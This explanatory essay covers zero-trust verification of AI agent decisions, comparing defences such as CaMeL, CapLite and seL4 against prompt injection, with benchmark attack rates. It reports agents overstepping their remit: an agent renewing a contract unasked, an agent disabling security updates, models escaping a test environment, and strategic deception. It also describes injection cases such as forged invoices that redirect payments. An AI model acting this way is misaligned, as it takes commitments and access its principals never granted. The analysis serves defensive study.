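# Treating an AI agent's decisions as compromised until verified: whether it can be done, and where it stops

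## What it means to treat a decision as compromised until verified

An AI agent is an AI model that repeatedly chooses and carries out actions through software tools to pursue a goal set by a person or organisation, called its principal. Companies use agents to write code, file expense claims and investigate faults in their systems. Agents do much of this without anyone watching each step, and they sometimes get it wrong. Security agencies and some of the companies that build agents therefore advise organisations to plan for misbehaviour and to check an agent's work before relying on it. In its strictest form, the advice is to treat every decision an agent makes as compromised, meaning not fit to act on, until it has passed a check. This approach comes from network security, where it applied to computers and user accounts. Much of the difficulty in applying it to agents arises because decisions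 differ from computers and accounts.

### From output to outcome

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop they run in. An agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs a person's input. When an employee asks it to file the receipts from a business trip, it transcribes each photograph, extracts the vendor and amount, picks a category and submits the claim. If the expenses system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has to choose a next step that nobody scripted, such as asking whether to look up the company's policy. Anthropic divides the system into four parts: the model; the harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model; the tools, such as email or expenses software; and the environment, meaning where the agent runs and which files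 and systems it can reach. People can place a check at any of these parts, but any of them can also fail. A well-trained model can still be exploited if its harness is badly configured.

One turn of the loop involves four things that people don't usually distinguish in everyday talk. The model's *output* is text, such as a line naming the payment tool, an amount and an account number. The *decision* is the choice expressed by that text, in this case to pay a particular invoice today to a particular account. The *action* is what the software does with the output, here a bank transfer. The *outcome* is what then happens in the world. A sound decision can lead to the wrong action if there is a mistake in the account number. It can also end badly if, for example, a supplier with healthy accounts loses its factory to a fire, while a careless decision can turn out well.

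A check can be placed between any two of these, but it matters most between decision and action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives an example. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and a file in the repository contains an instruction to switch off a security test. The agent may well propose the change, but if the repository's own rules block it, the attempt fails and the test stays on.

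### A purchasing agent

A manufacturer might use an AI agent to pay invoices. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order, the delivery record and the supplier's details on file, then either pays it or passes it to a clerk. This decision is narrow because the agent has few options and the firm already holds most of the records needed to check which one is right.

When the factory needs a new source of pump housings, the same agent searches the market, reads quotations, weighs price against delivery time and the risk that a small supplier goes bankrupt, and places an order. That decision is open-ended. Nobody has listed all the options, sensible buyers would disagree about how to weigh these factors, and the factory will never learn how the rejected suppliers would have performed.

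### Attack, error and wrong aim

Either kind of decision can be bad for any of three reasons. An attacker may have steered it through prompt injection. For example, a forged invoice might contain hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details, which the agent then follows. The agent may also be mistaken, reading $1,150 as $11,500 or inventing a delivery. Or it may pursue something its principal did not want. For example, an agent told to cut purchasing costs might drop the second supplier that the factory kept for emergencies.

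All of these appear in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other security agencies. Their example of a wrong aim is an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots. They also warn of strategic deception, in which a system gives false information or conceals what it can do.

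In computer security, "compromised" originally referred only to attacks, such as an intruder taking control of an account, and not to honest mistakes. With agents, the word has spread to failures that involve no attacker. In *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, writes that an agent which drifts away from its user's intent is "indistinguishable from an insider attack". This seems right about damage, since the harm is the same either way, and much of the containment is the same too. The comparison holds less well for checking. Honest errors tend to vary, so a second look has a fair chance of catching them, but an attacker can study the check and look for whatever gets past it. An agent with a wrong aim may make the same bad choice every time and leave records that look correct.

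### Three readings of the stance

Treating a decision as compromised until verified can mean assuming that it is bad, or withholding judgment until the evidence is in. It can also mean only that the decision has no effect until it passes a check, whatever anyone believes about it in the meantime.

Suppose the purchasing agent is right 99% of the time, so that ten of every 1,000 decisions are bad. A manager who believes each decision to be bad is wrong about the other 990. A manager who suspends judgement avoids those 990 false beliefs but ignores the useful information in the agent's record, and still has to decide whether the firm should pay the invoice due on Friday.

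Withholding effect asks for no false belief and no pretended ignorance. A pharmacist can think a doctor excellent and still check every prescription. Whether the policy is worth its cost depends on a handful of quantities. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are bad and *d* the share of those that the check catches. Let *L* be the loss when a bad decision goes through and *c* the cost of one check. The check will also stop some good decisions; let *f* be the share of good decisions it stops and *h* the cost of each such stop. If stopping a bad decision avoids its whole loss, then holding everything until it passes pays, on average, when

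*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *h*

The figures in this example are invented but plausible. Suppose a bad payment loses $20,000. A check costs $5, catches nine in ten bad decisions, and wrongly stops 2% of good ones at $50 each. Without checks, the 1,000 decisions lose $200,000. With them, the firm spends $5,000 on checking and about $1,000 on needless stops, and loses $20,000 to the one bad decision that slips through, for a total of roughly $26,000. The policy therefore saves about $174,000, even though 99% of the decisions it holds back are fine. It stops saving money once the loss from a bad decision falls below about $670, so a firm with mostly small invoices should use a different policy.

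With the same figures, the check stops about 29 decisions, of which only nine are bad. So a decision that fails the check is still more likely to be good than bad, and a clerk who reviews the stopped decisions will mostly deal with honest suppliers. A *false pass* is a bad decision that the checker lets through, and a *false hold* is a good one that it stops.

Default distrust here means that a decision has no effect, or nobody relies on it, until it passes a check. This policy doesn't catch every failure. If the agent wrongly decides *not* to pay an invoice, there is no action to check, and the supplier goes unpaid without anyone's approval. OpenAI points to another gap with an agent that reads customer files and drafts replies. A person can approve or refuse sending a reply, but by then the agent has already read the sensitive files. Holding a decision for a check also has consequences,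 such as late payment.

### What zero trust checks

Corporate networks used to rely on a perimeter firewall to keep strangers out, and anyone who got inside, including an intruder, could reach a great deal. The alternative took shape over the 2000s and became known as zero trust. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits the name to John Kindervag, who was an analyst at the research firm Forrester when he coined it. It defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions "in the face of a network viewed as compromised".

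Zero trust works request by request. A subject, which may be a person, a device or a program, asks for a resource such as a database. A policy engine grants or refuses the request based on the organisation's rules and what it has on record about the subject, including its identity, the state of its device, the time and place, and its past behaviour. A second component then opens or closes the connection, and an enforcement point in front of the resource blocks everything else. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another, and the system can check again during a session. Rose and colleagues compare the old arrangement to an airport where passengers clear one checkpoint and are then trusted throughout the departure area. Zero trust moves the checkpoints closer to the gates, which shrinks the area where people are trusted without another check.

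Under zero trust, machines should "always act as if an attacker is present", but nobody in the organisation has to believe that the accountant is a spy. Zero trust is therefore a precedent, and a successful one in its own field, for keeping a decision from taking effect until it is verified, but not for believing the worst of everybody.

In Rose and colleagues' account, the gate checks only authentication, which establishes that the subject is who it claims to be, and authorisation, which establishes that it may have what it asks for. They acknowledge that an attacker with a real human resources employee's credentials and laptop may still get into the employee database. They also foresaw, in 2020, that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing something the attacker had no right to do.

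If the purchasing agent picks a bad supplier, a zero-trust system still approves the order, provided the agent's identity is genuine, it has permission to place orders, and the sum is within its limit. Zero trust checks who is asking and whether they are allowed to, but not whether the request is wise. That was tolerable with a human buyer, because the firm had hired the buyer for their judgement and could ask about it afterwards, but an agent's judgement is itself in doubt.

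A zero-trust policy engine can refuse a request that departs from the usual pattern of behaviour. This helps against theft, but it doesn't show whether a decision is good. The engine might refuse a first order from an excellent new supplier because it is unusual, yet allow a tenth renewal with a mediocre one.

OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices, notices that the firm's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The vendor may be approved and the amount within limits, but renewal commits the firm to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. OpenAI proposes limiting the agent's authority to its task and requiring independent approval for new commitments. These controls solve part of the problem, because they can stop the renewal without an assessment of whether the subscription is worth having. They do little when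 the agent's task is to choose suppliers, because good and bad choices both fall within that task.

The gap can also appear when an agent is being helpful. Clinton recounts how Anthropic, in November 2025, moved its incident-response agent to a newer model without changing anything else, including its tools, permissions and prompts. During an incident, the agent found the root cause, noticed that no human had arrived yet, and messaged a second agent with access to the code to ask for a fix. The agent had not done this before, but its existing permissions allowed all of it, so access control did not stop it. A person reviewed the fix before it reached production, and that review was the only point at which anyone asked whether the change was a good idea.

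### The advice of 2026

The Australian directorate wrote the guidance with the cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom and two American bodies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand centre, gives the publication date as 1 May 2026. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put resilience, reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. A person needs to approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

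One of the agencies' scenarios could describe the manufacturer. A company lets an agent manage procurement approvals and, to reduce friction, gives it wide access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, and then alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because the attacker did all this under the agent's trusted identity.

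The guidance expresses a milder default distrust than a summary suggests. It assumes for planning purposes that agents may behave unexpectedly, but this is an assumption about systems and implies nothing about any single decision. The agencies reserve prior approval for high-impact actions. They are stricter in limiting agents to low-risk tasks. An agent with access to the payment system is hardly low-risk, so a firm that followed the advice to the letter would keep the purchasing agent away from most of its work, even if its decisions were checked. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners justify such caution by writing that gaps in present evaluation methods can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible", which suggests that more verification may not be able to replace the restriction.

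Some companies are already well past the low-risk limit. Clinton reports that by July 2026 an internal agent system wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff and agents submitted for review. The system ran on temporary machines without access to production credentials, and a person reviewed its code before it was merged.

Anthropic published its own guide, *Zero Trust for AI agents*, on 27 May 2026. The company's page for the guide repeats the older maxims nearly whole: "trust nothing, verify everything, and assume breach has already occurred". It then lists what has to change for agents: their identities should rest on cryptography, their permissions should cover one task at a time, and their stored memory needs protection from tampering. The news site ForkLog reports that at the scheme's entry level, each running agent gets its own cryptographic identity and short-lived access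 tokens, and the system denies anything not expressly allowed.

The larger addition is a principle called least agency. Zero trust already had least privilege, which gives a user or program only the access its job requires. Least agency also limits an agent's freedom to choose. The security newsletter Resilient Cyber gives the example of an agent that needs to look something up in a database. It should get a form with a few fields to fill in, and no way to write arbitrary commands. The idea is older than Anthropic's guide. Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, a critical commentary, traces it to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a group that publishes security advice. For the manufacturer, least agency might mean a banking tool that can only pay approved invoices to accounts already on file.

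This rules out many bad decisions, with almost no drawback for invoices. It cannot rank the decisions that remain, and with suppliers, choosing among many options is the reason for using an agent. Anthropic concedes that traditional access controls will not prevent agents from misusing permissions they legitimately hold. Clinton says a security chief's job is to make the risk from agents "legible and bounded", and that the risk cannot be brought to zero.

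### Four positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do. Those who favor distrust by default want every consequential decision approved before it takes effect, with the power to approve kept out of the agent's reach. Others would check only the result, arguing that an answer with good enough evidence is equally good whoever produced it. A third group objects to both approaches, arguing that distrust cannot be a general rule because every check relies on something unchecked, and a firm that tried to verify everything would get no work out of its agents. A fourth group would set the amount of checking by the stakes and the agent's record. A $40 invoice might go through with an occasional spot check, while a three-year supply contract would wait for a person to read it.

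## The case for distrust by default, with authority kept outside the model

Security engineers who want every consequential decision approved outside the agent base their argument on how a language model reads. A purchasing agent receives the firm's instructions, the user's request, the purchase order and whatever the supplier wrote on the invoice as one stream of text. Nothing in that stream reliably marks which words the model should obey. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can therefore try to give it orders, and a firm that pays invoices has to accept text from outsiders.

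### Instructions and data in one stream

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compared prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and if a careless website pastes a visitor's text straight into a query, the visitor can type something the database runs as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that engineers fixed this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

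A language model has no equivalent boundary between instructions and other text. It predicts the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text so far, and instructions are part of that text. Developers can mark untrusted passages, train the model to prioritize its principal's instructions, or screen incoming text for signs of an attack. David C thinks these measures are worth having, but says they impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. They make a successful attack less likely but don't rule one out.

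David C suggests thinking of the model as a *confused deputy*, a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them. In the standard example, which the computer scientist Norm Hardy gave in 1988, a compiler had permission to write to its operator's billing file, and a user got it to overwrite the bills by naming that file as the place for ordinary output. Engineers can usually fix such a program by making each request carry the requester's own authority. But David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to assume that whoever writes to the model can use every tool it has. On that assumption, any supplier who can send the purchasing agent an invoice has access to the payment system.

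The hijack is also hard to spot afterwards, because the agent still acts under its own credentials and in its usual style. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (Schneier on Security, October 2025) that the attack "is indistinguishable from normal operation because it is normal operation". (OODA stands for observe, orient, decide, act, a description of decision-making.) They add that the damage can outlast the document that caused it. If the agent summarises its conversation to save space, the summary may carry the planted instruction forward, and if the operator wipes the memory, the agent loses the context it needs.

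Schneier and Raghavan liken this to an attack that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler turns source code, which people can read, into the form a machine runs. Thompson first altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the login program, it added a secret password. He then altered it again so that whenever it compiled a new version of the compiler, it added both alterations. After compiling this once, he could delete both alterations from the source code. People reading the source of either program would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding both with the existing compiler would add the secret password again. He concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from untrusted code.

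A model is harder to inspect than Thompson's compiler because its behaviour is encoded in billions of numbers, with no source code to read. An attacker might poison its training data and wait years to exploit the result. Still, Thompson showed only that inspection can't rule out tampering, and most compilers have not been tampered with. His argument also applies to whatever checks the agent, since the checker runs on compilers and processors that its owners have not fully examined. Security engineers therefore try to shrink the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for a check to be reliable, and a language model is about the worst component to include.

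### Why a good average is little comfort

Suppose again that the purchasing agent is right 99% of the time. If its mistakes are accidents, they fall on large and small invoices alike. But an attacker who discovers a kind of invoice the agent mishandles will send that kind again, for the largest sum the agent can pay. The attacker then partly controls both the share of bad decisions and the loss from each one in the formula for whether checking is worthwhile.

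The success rate for a single attack can understate the risk from an attacker who can try repeatedly. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, one strong attack got through Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time, so some targets evidently withstood repeated attacks.

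The attacker can also choose which environment to attack. VentureBeat, citing the system card for the next version, Opus 4.6, reported that attacks in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

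### Letting ordinary code decide

David C advises relying on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule however persuasive the text was. The model proposes an action, and the code authorises or rejects it.

The simplest version is least privilege. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, tested it on a benchmark that most later work has used. The benchmark sets agents 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, travel and banking software. Each of its 629 security cases pairs a task with an attacker's goal planted in the data that the agent would read. Ordinary code then checks the state of the simulated world to see whether the user or the attacker got what they wanted, because the planted text might also fool a model used as the judge.

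One defence makes the model pick the tools a task needs before it reads anything untrusted, then removes the rest. An agent asked to summarise email then can't send any. This defence cut the success rate of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o from roughly half to 7.5%. It fails when the agent can't know in advance which tools it will need. It also fails when the task's own tools are enough to carry out the attack, as they were in 17% of cases. An agent that pays invoices has this second problem, because it needs a tool that moves money.

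Clinton recommends applying least agency down to single actions, so that an agent that must never delete a database has no delete command. Clinton also describes a list of permitted destinations for outgoing traffic as the strongest control against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent then has nowhere to send stolen data. This control is weaker where a permitted channel reaches outsiders. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if a sandbox allows email, an attacker can still use a planted instruction to send sensitive data out in a plausible message.

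When an agent loses access to a tool matters as much as which tools it has. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, shows that an agent can leak an account number if it reads a hostile email, looks up the number, and only then loses its ability to send messages. Removing that ability just after it reads the email still allows a leak if the agent already has private information in memory. The agent has to lose the tool no later than its first read of untrusted content. Approvals have a similar weakness. If a person approves "the next message" and not its exact contents, a hijacked model can use the approval to send a message of its own.

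### Labels, CaMeL and CapLite

A firm that can't take the payment tool away can instead track where each value came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and others at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, does this and also separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on that system, describes how CaMeL works. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan in restricted Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan. When the plan needs something from an untrusted document, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools and can only return a value, such as an amount or an address. The interpreter labels that value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in code checks the tool, the arguments and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

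A hidden instruction can therefore reach only the second model, where the most it can do is corrupt a value. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example where the plan sends a message to an address found in an email. The planted text can't change the subject or body, and the address stays labelled as untrusted throughout the program. The label blocks nothing unless someone writes a policy that uses it, such as one forbidding payments to an account number taken from an email.

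Moving enforcement into code achieves little if the model drafts the rules that the code enforces. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences on 15 models with publicly available weights, most of them small. In a system called Progent, the agent's own model writes a policy saying which calls to permit, and attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. Two similar systems, IPIGuard and DRIFT, let attacks through on 13 and 11. In CaMeL, people write the policies and the planner writes the program that runs. CaMeL failed in a different way. On one model, 68% of episodes ended without a program that would run, which loses the task but does not let the attacker in.

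CapLite sets and enforces its rules in code, without the model. Code sorts tools into those that read and those that change something, using their names and descriptions, and identifies the arguments that decide whom or what a change affects, such as recipients and amounts. A planner that sees only the user's request then commits to a list of changes, leaving blanks for anything that has to be looked up. A reader gathers information but can't add to the list. To fill a blank, the model chooses among values that code has extracted from what the reader found. Before allowing a change, code checks that every recipient, amount, account or similar value matches one the user stated. If a value appears only in a document, the system asks the user to confirm it.

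This works well for a request to pay $1,150 to a named account, but much less well for "pay this week's invoices", which names no accounts or amounts, so the system would have to ask about every invoice. A firm could adapt the idea by treating its supplier register and purchase orders as part of the request, provided that outsiders can't write to those records.

### An invoice in the seL4 design

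All of these checks run on an operating system, and a fault there can undo them. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the software that controlled their only way out. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) cites that escape as a reason to enforce an agent's limits in the kernel, the innermost part of an operating system.

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough for its developers to have proved that it does what its specification requires. It controls access through capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each identify an object and specify what the holder may do with it. A program without the token can't use the object. Alhindi gives every agent and every tool its own isolated compartment and fixes the capabilities before the system starts. When an agent calls the bank tool, the kernel attaches a number identifying the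 caller, so a hijacked agent can't pass itself off as another.

Alhindi built a team of five agents to handle a small firm's invoices. One reads supplier email, one compares invoices with orders and receipts, one approves payments, one makes them, and a coordinator divides up the work and maintains the bank's list of payees. Alhindi then sent the team a genuine-looking invoice for a real order, from a supplier's usual address. It included a claim that the supplier had changed banks and an instruction to any AI assistant to update the account on file.

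The email agent read the instruction, but its only tool was the inbox, so it couldn't pay anyone or edit the payee list. It could still describe the message to the invoice agent, which could pass it to the coordinator. The coordinator had permission to edit payees because adding suppliers was part of its job. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinator 23 times, and in seven of those the coordinator changed the supplier's account. In one run it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers. No money went to the attacker, because the approvals already named the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one. The kernel enforced permissions correctly throughout, but every step was within some agent's permissions.

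Alhindi could predict this route before starting the system. Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the power to change or send something. Each of the five agents passed that test on its own, but four failed it when Alhindi traced how text could travel between them.

The fix replaced the email agent with a small program that contains no model. The program extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards everything else. In another 40 runs, no part of the instruction reached any agent and no account changed. The agents still had to compare the total with the purchase order, because the program would also pass on a false total.

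This works for invoices because the firm needs only four facts from each. An agent choosing a supplier of pump housings has to read the quotations, including the paragraphs about lead times, warranties and why the price is higher than last year. An extractor that removed everything an attacker might write would remove most of what the agent needs to choose.

### What the defences stopped, and what they cost

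The table gives the main AgentDojo results for these designs. Xu and colleagues used all four simulated settings and averaged over their 15 models. Alhindi used only banking and Slack, with one small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, so the two papers' rows are not comparable.

| Design | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (Xu and colleagues) | 16.7% | 50.2% | 59.4% |
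| Progent | 4.9% | 40.6% | 43.8% |
| IPIGuard | 3.1% | 35.7% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 34.9% | 35.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.14% | 27.2% | 24.9% |
| CapLite | 0% | 29.0% | 28.1% |
| seL4, every tool available (Alhindi) | 48% | 46% | 68% |
| seL4, only the task's tools | 7% | 43% | 58% |

None of the attacks on CapLite succeeded in 13,935 attacked episodes. Xu and colleagues also wrote two attacks aimed at their own design, and those failed too. In a trial on eight of the models, 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded when they removed the final check, and 53 succeeded when they kept the check but let the planner add changes after reading untrusted text. The design therefore needs both the final check and the ban on such changes.

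Much of the seemingly severe loss in completed tasks comes from using small models, because CaMeL needs a planner that writes working programs. With Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4, which usually writes programs that work, CaMeL completed 55.5% of tasks under attack, compared with 63.4% for the same model undefended, and no attack succeeded against CaMeL. This fits with earlier results. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks at comparable task performance, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning.

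Alhindi reports no statistically significant loss of completed tasks for seL4, but with only 37 tasks, the fall from 68% to 58% could easily be real. The set of tools was also a best case, because Alhindi took it from the benchmark's own solutions. A firm that grants permissions before it knows the task would probably grant more.

### Do stronger models need less of this?

Xu and colleagues found that, without a defence, stronger models carried out more of the planted instructions. The attack success rate rose from about 7% on the smallest model to 30% on the largest in Alibaba's Qwen3 family, and from under 1% to 38% in the Gemma 4 family. Debenedetti and colleagues saw the same tendency in 2024. Attacks succeeded 1% of the time against Cohere's Command R+, which completed 25% of tasks, and 48% of the time against GPT-4o, which completed 69%.

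Both sets of results have exceptions. Claude 3 Opus completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o, but only 11% of attacks on it succeeded. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, the larger of the two models that Xu and colleagues tested was hijacked less often than the smaller.

AI laboratories report that their models are becoming more resistant to prompt injection. In a Gray Swan benchmark in July 2026, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8, according to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded across 129 scenarios in browser tests. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* records a further improvement in September with Anthropic's Fable 5.1.

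Progress elsewhere was slower. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stood at 20.0% within 15 attempts, almost the same as its predecessor. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in the chat window much better than attacks through tools, which is how they would reach a purchasing agent.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. AgentDojo counts an attack as successful only if the agent completes the attacker's goal, and a weak model may obey the planted text but fail to complete the task. Part of the rise in attack success with model size therefore reflects greater competence. Xu and colleagues also tested models with publicly available weights against one published attack, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. The laboratories test their own products, which they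 train to resist injection, and some of their tests use attackers who adapt and try repeatedly. A more capable model is more useful to whoever controls it, but training can make it harder to take control of.

Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark. On the Gray Swan benchmark above, 0.5% of single attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8. VentureBeat reports 7.03% for the same model in a coding test against an adaptive attacker, or 2.09% with safeguards on. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, although PromptArmor sells a security product.

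In the post on Opus 5, Schneier writes that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", which is a stronger claim than the argument from architecture supports. David C says only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection, and he is writing about current models. The case for distrust doesn't depend on prevention being impossible, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the 2.0% rate applied to the purchasing agent and that a bad payment still lost $20,000. Each attacker willing to send 15 invoices would then cost the firm $400 on average. A rule that the bank tool pays only accounts on file would prevent most of that loss, whichever model the firm used.

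### What the guarantees cover

CapLite guarantees two things whatever the model does, as long as the code is correct and has classified the tools correctly. First, it carries out only the changes that the planner committed to before reading anything untrusted, in order and without skipping any, though it may stop before the end of the list. Second, the user has stated or confirmed every recipient, amount, account or similar value in those changes. Planted text can still influence dates, the wording of messages, what the agent looks up and what it tells the user at the end.

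Dongol gives a machine-checked proof about secrecy. It compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. If the agent's first untrusted read permanently removes every tool that an injection could use, an attacker can learn nothing from the agent that the twin wouldn't also have revealed. The proof assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call, that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance, and that the attacker can't time the agent's messages. It doesn't cover a hijack that leaks nothing, such as a payment to the wrong account. It also doesn't cover agents that choose every step as they go, as an agent searching the market for a supplier usually does, because they have no fixed plan for the twin to follow.

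The seL4 proofs show that a component can change only what its capabilities allow. This should hold whether an agent is under attack, mistaken, or pursuing an aim of its own. Alhindi tested the extreme case by replacing the model with a script that did everything the attacker wanted. The kernel stopped 181 of the 248 attacks that had worked when every tool was available. The proofs don't cover the prototype, which ran on emulated hardware in an unverified configuration.

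All three establish that untrusted text can't widen the agent's authority beyond limits set in advance, but not that the agent uses its authority well. Every attack that got past the seL4 limits used only tools that the user's own task required. About half of them used the payment tool to send money to the attacker, because the permission to send money didn't limit who could receive it. CapLite or a CaMeL policy could block those payments by checking the recipient, which is a good reason to combine them with seL4.

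Checking the recipient doesn't help when the harm lies in the choice itself. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with planted text that makes the agent recommend that hotel. The agent calls no forbidden tool and sends nothing to a stranger. A supplier's quotation could influence the purchasing agent in the same way, and so could an honest mistake about delivery times. CapLite would require confirmation before placing the resulting order, because the user never named the supplier. A person would then have to judge the choice, and may know only what is in the agent's summary.

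### Fast, smart, secure

Schneier and Raghavan call the trade-off a trilemma: "Fast, smart, secure; pick any two." In their account, a fast and smart agent can't verify its inputs, a smart and secure one has to check everything slowly, and a fast and secure one has deliberately limited abilities.

CapLite used 17,100 tokens per episode, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent, and no attack succeeded. But it completed only 29% of tasks under attack, compared with the undefended agent's 50%. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens on the same models, largely because the models repeatedly had to repair programs that wouldn't run. On the larger Gemma model, CaMeL's task completion rate fell by only about eight percentage points, so the loss of ability shrinks as planners improve. Alhindi didn't measure speed, but points out that the kernel's check takes far less time than a call to the model.

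These results suggest that the trilemma is too strict for routine work. Schneier and Raghavan assume that checking is slow because AI can't be trusted to do it. But ordinary code can compare an account number with a register in a fraction of a second, so a competent agent whose invoice payments are checked this way can be fast, useful and secure against redirected payments. The trilemma applies better to choosing a supplier, because the agent has to weigh untrusted text to do that job and code has no register to check its choice against.

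## The case for checking the result and ignoring its source

When ordinary code checks an account number against a supplier register, the result is the same whether the number was typed by a clerk, a careless agent or a hijacked one. Some computer scientists and mathematicians want to rely on checks like this wherever they can. They argue that people lose little by distrusting whoever produced an answer if they can check the answer itself, and that with a strong enough check the producer's track record hardly matters.

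### Checking one answer at a time

In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *program checking*, which tests a program's output on one input without proving the program correct on every input. The checker can run the program on other inputs, but it must do less work than the program. It should accept the output if the program is always correct, and almost certainly reject it if it is wrong, however the program behaves.

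One example concerns two networks that may have the same shape once their labels are ignored. Suppose a program reports that the shapes differ. The checker tosses a coin to pick one network, shuffles its labels, and asks the program whether the result has the same shape as the first network. If the shapes really differ, a correct program can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which network it came from, so a program that keeps to its false claim has to guess. The checker catches it half the time, and repeating the test soon exposes it.

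Rusins Freivalds had found an even simpler check in 1977, for matrix multiplication. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and multiplying two *n* by *n* matrices in the ordinary way takes *n*³ multiplications of numbers. To test whether a program's output *C* equals *A* times *B*, the checker makes a column *r* of *n* random zeros and ones, computes *Br* and then *A*(*Br*), and compares the result with *Cr*. Each of these three products takes at most *n*² multiplications, so the check for 1,000 by 1,000 matrices takes at most three million multiplications instead of a billion.

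A correct product always passes. If *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), the checker gets (22, 50) on one side and (22, 51) on the other, and catches the error. With *r* = (1, 0), it misses the error, because the zero cancels the faulty column and both sides equal (19, 43). Two of the four possible choices of *r* catch the error.

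Each trial misses a wrong product with probability at most 1/2. Let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has a nonzero entry *d* in some row *i* and column *j*. Entry *i* of *Dr* is then *d* × *r*ⱼ plus terms that don't involve *r*ⱼ. The trial misses the error only if that entry is zero, and whatever the other coin tosses are, at most one of the two values of *r*ⱼ makes it zero. The probability that 20 independent trials all miss the error is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰, or one in 1,048,576. For the larger matrices, the 20 trials take about 6% of the work of an ordinary multiplication.

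Unlike an agent's average success rate, this probability comes from the checker's coin tosses, so it holds even if an attacker makes every product wrong. The attacker must not learn the tosses before committing to an answer, or it could build a wrong product that passes. An attacker who submits a million wrong products might still get one through, but doubling the number of trials cuts each one's chance of passing to less than one in a trillion.

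### Answers that come with evidence

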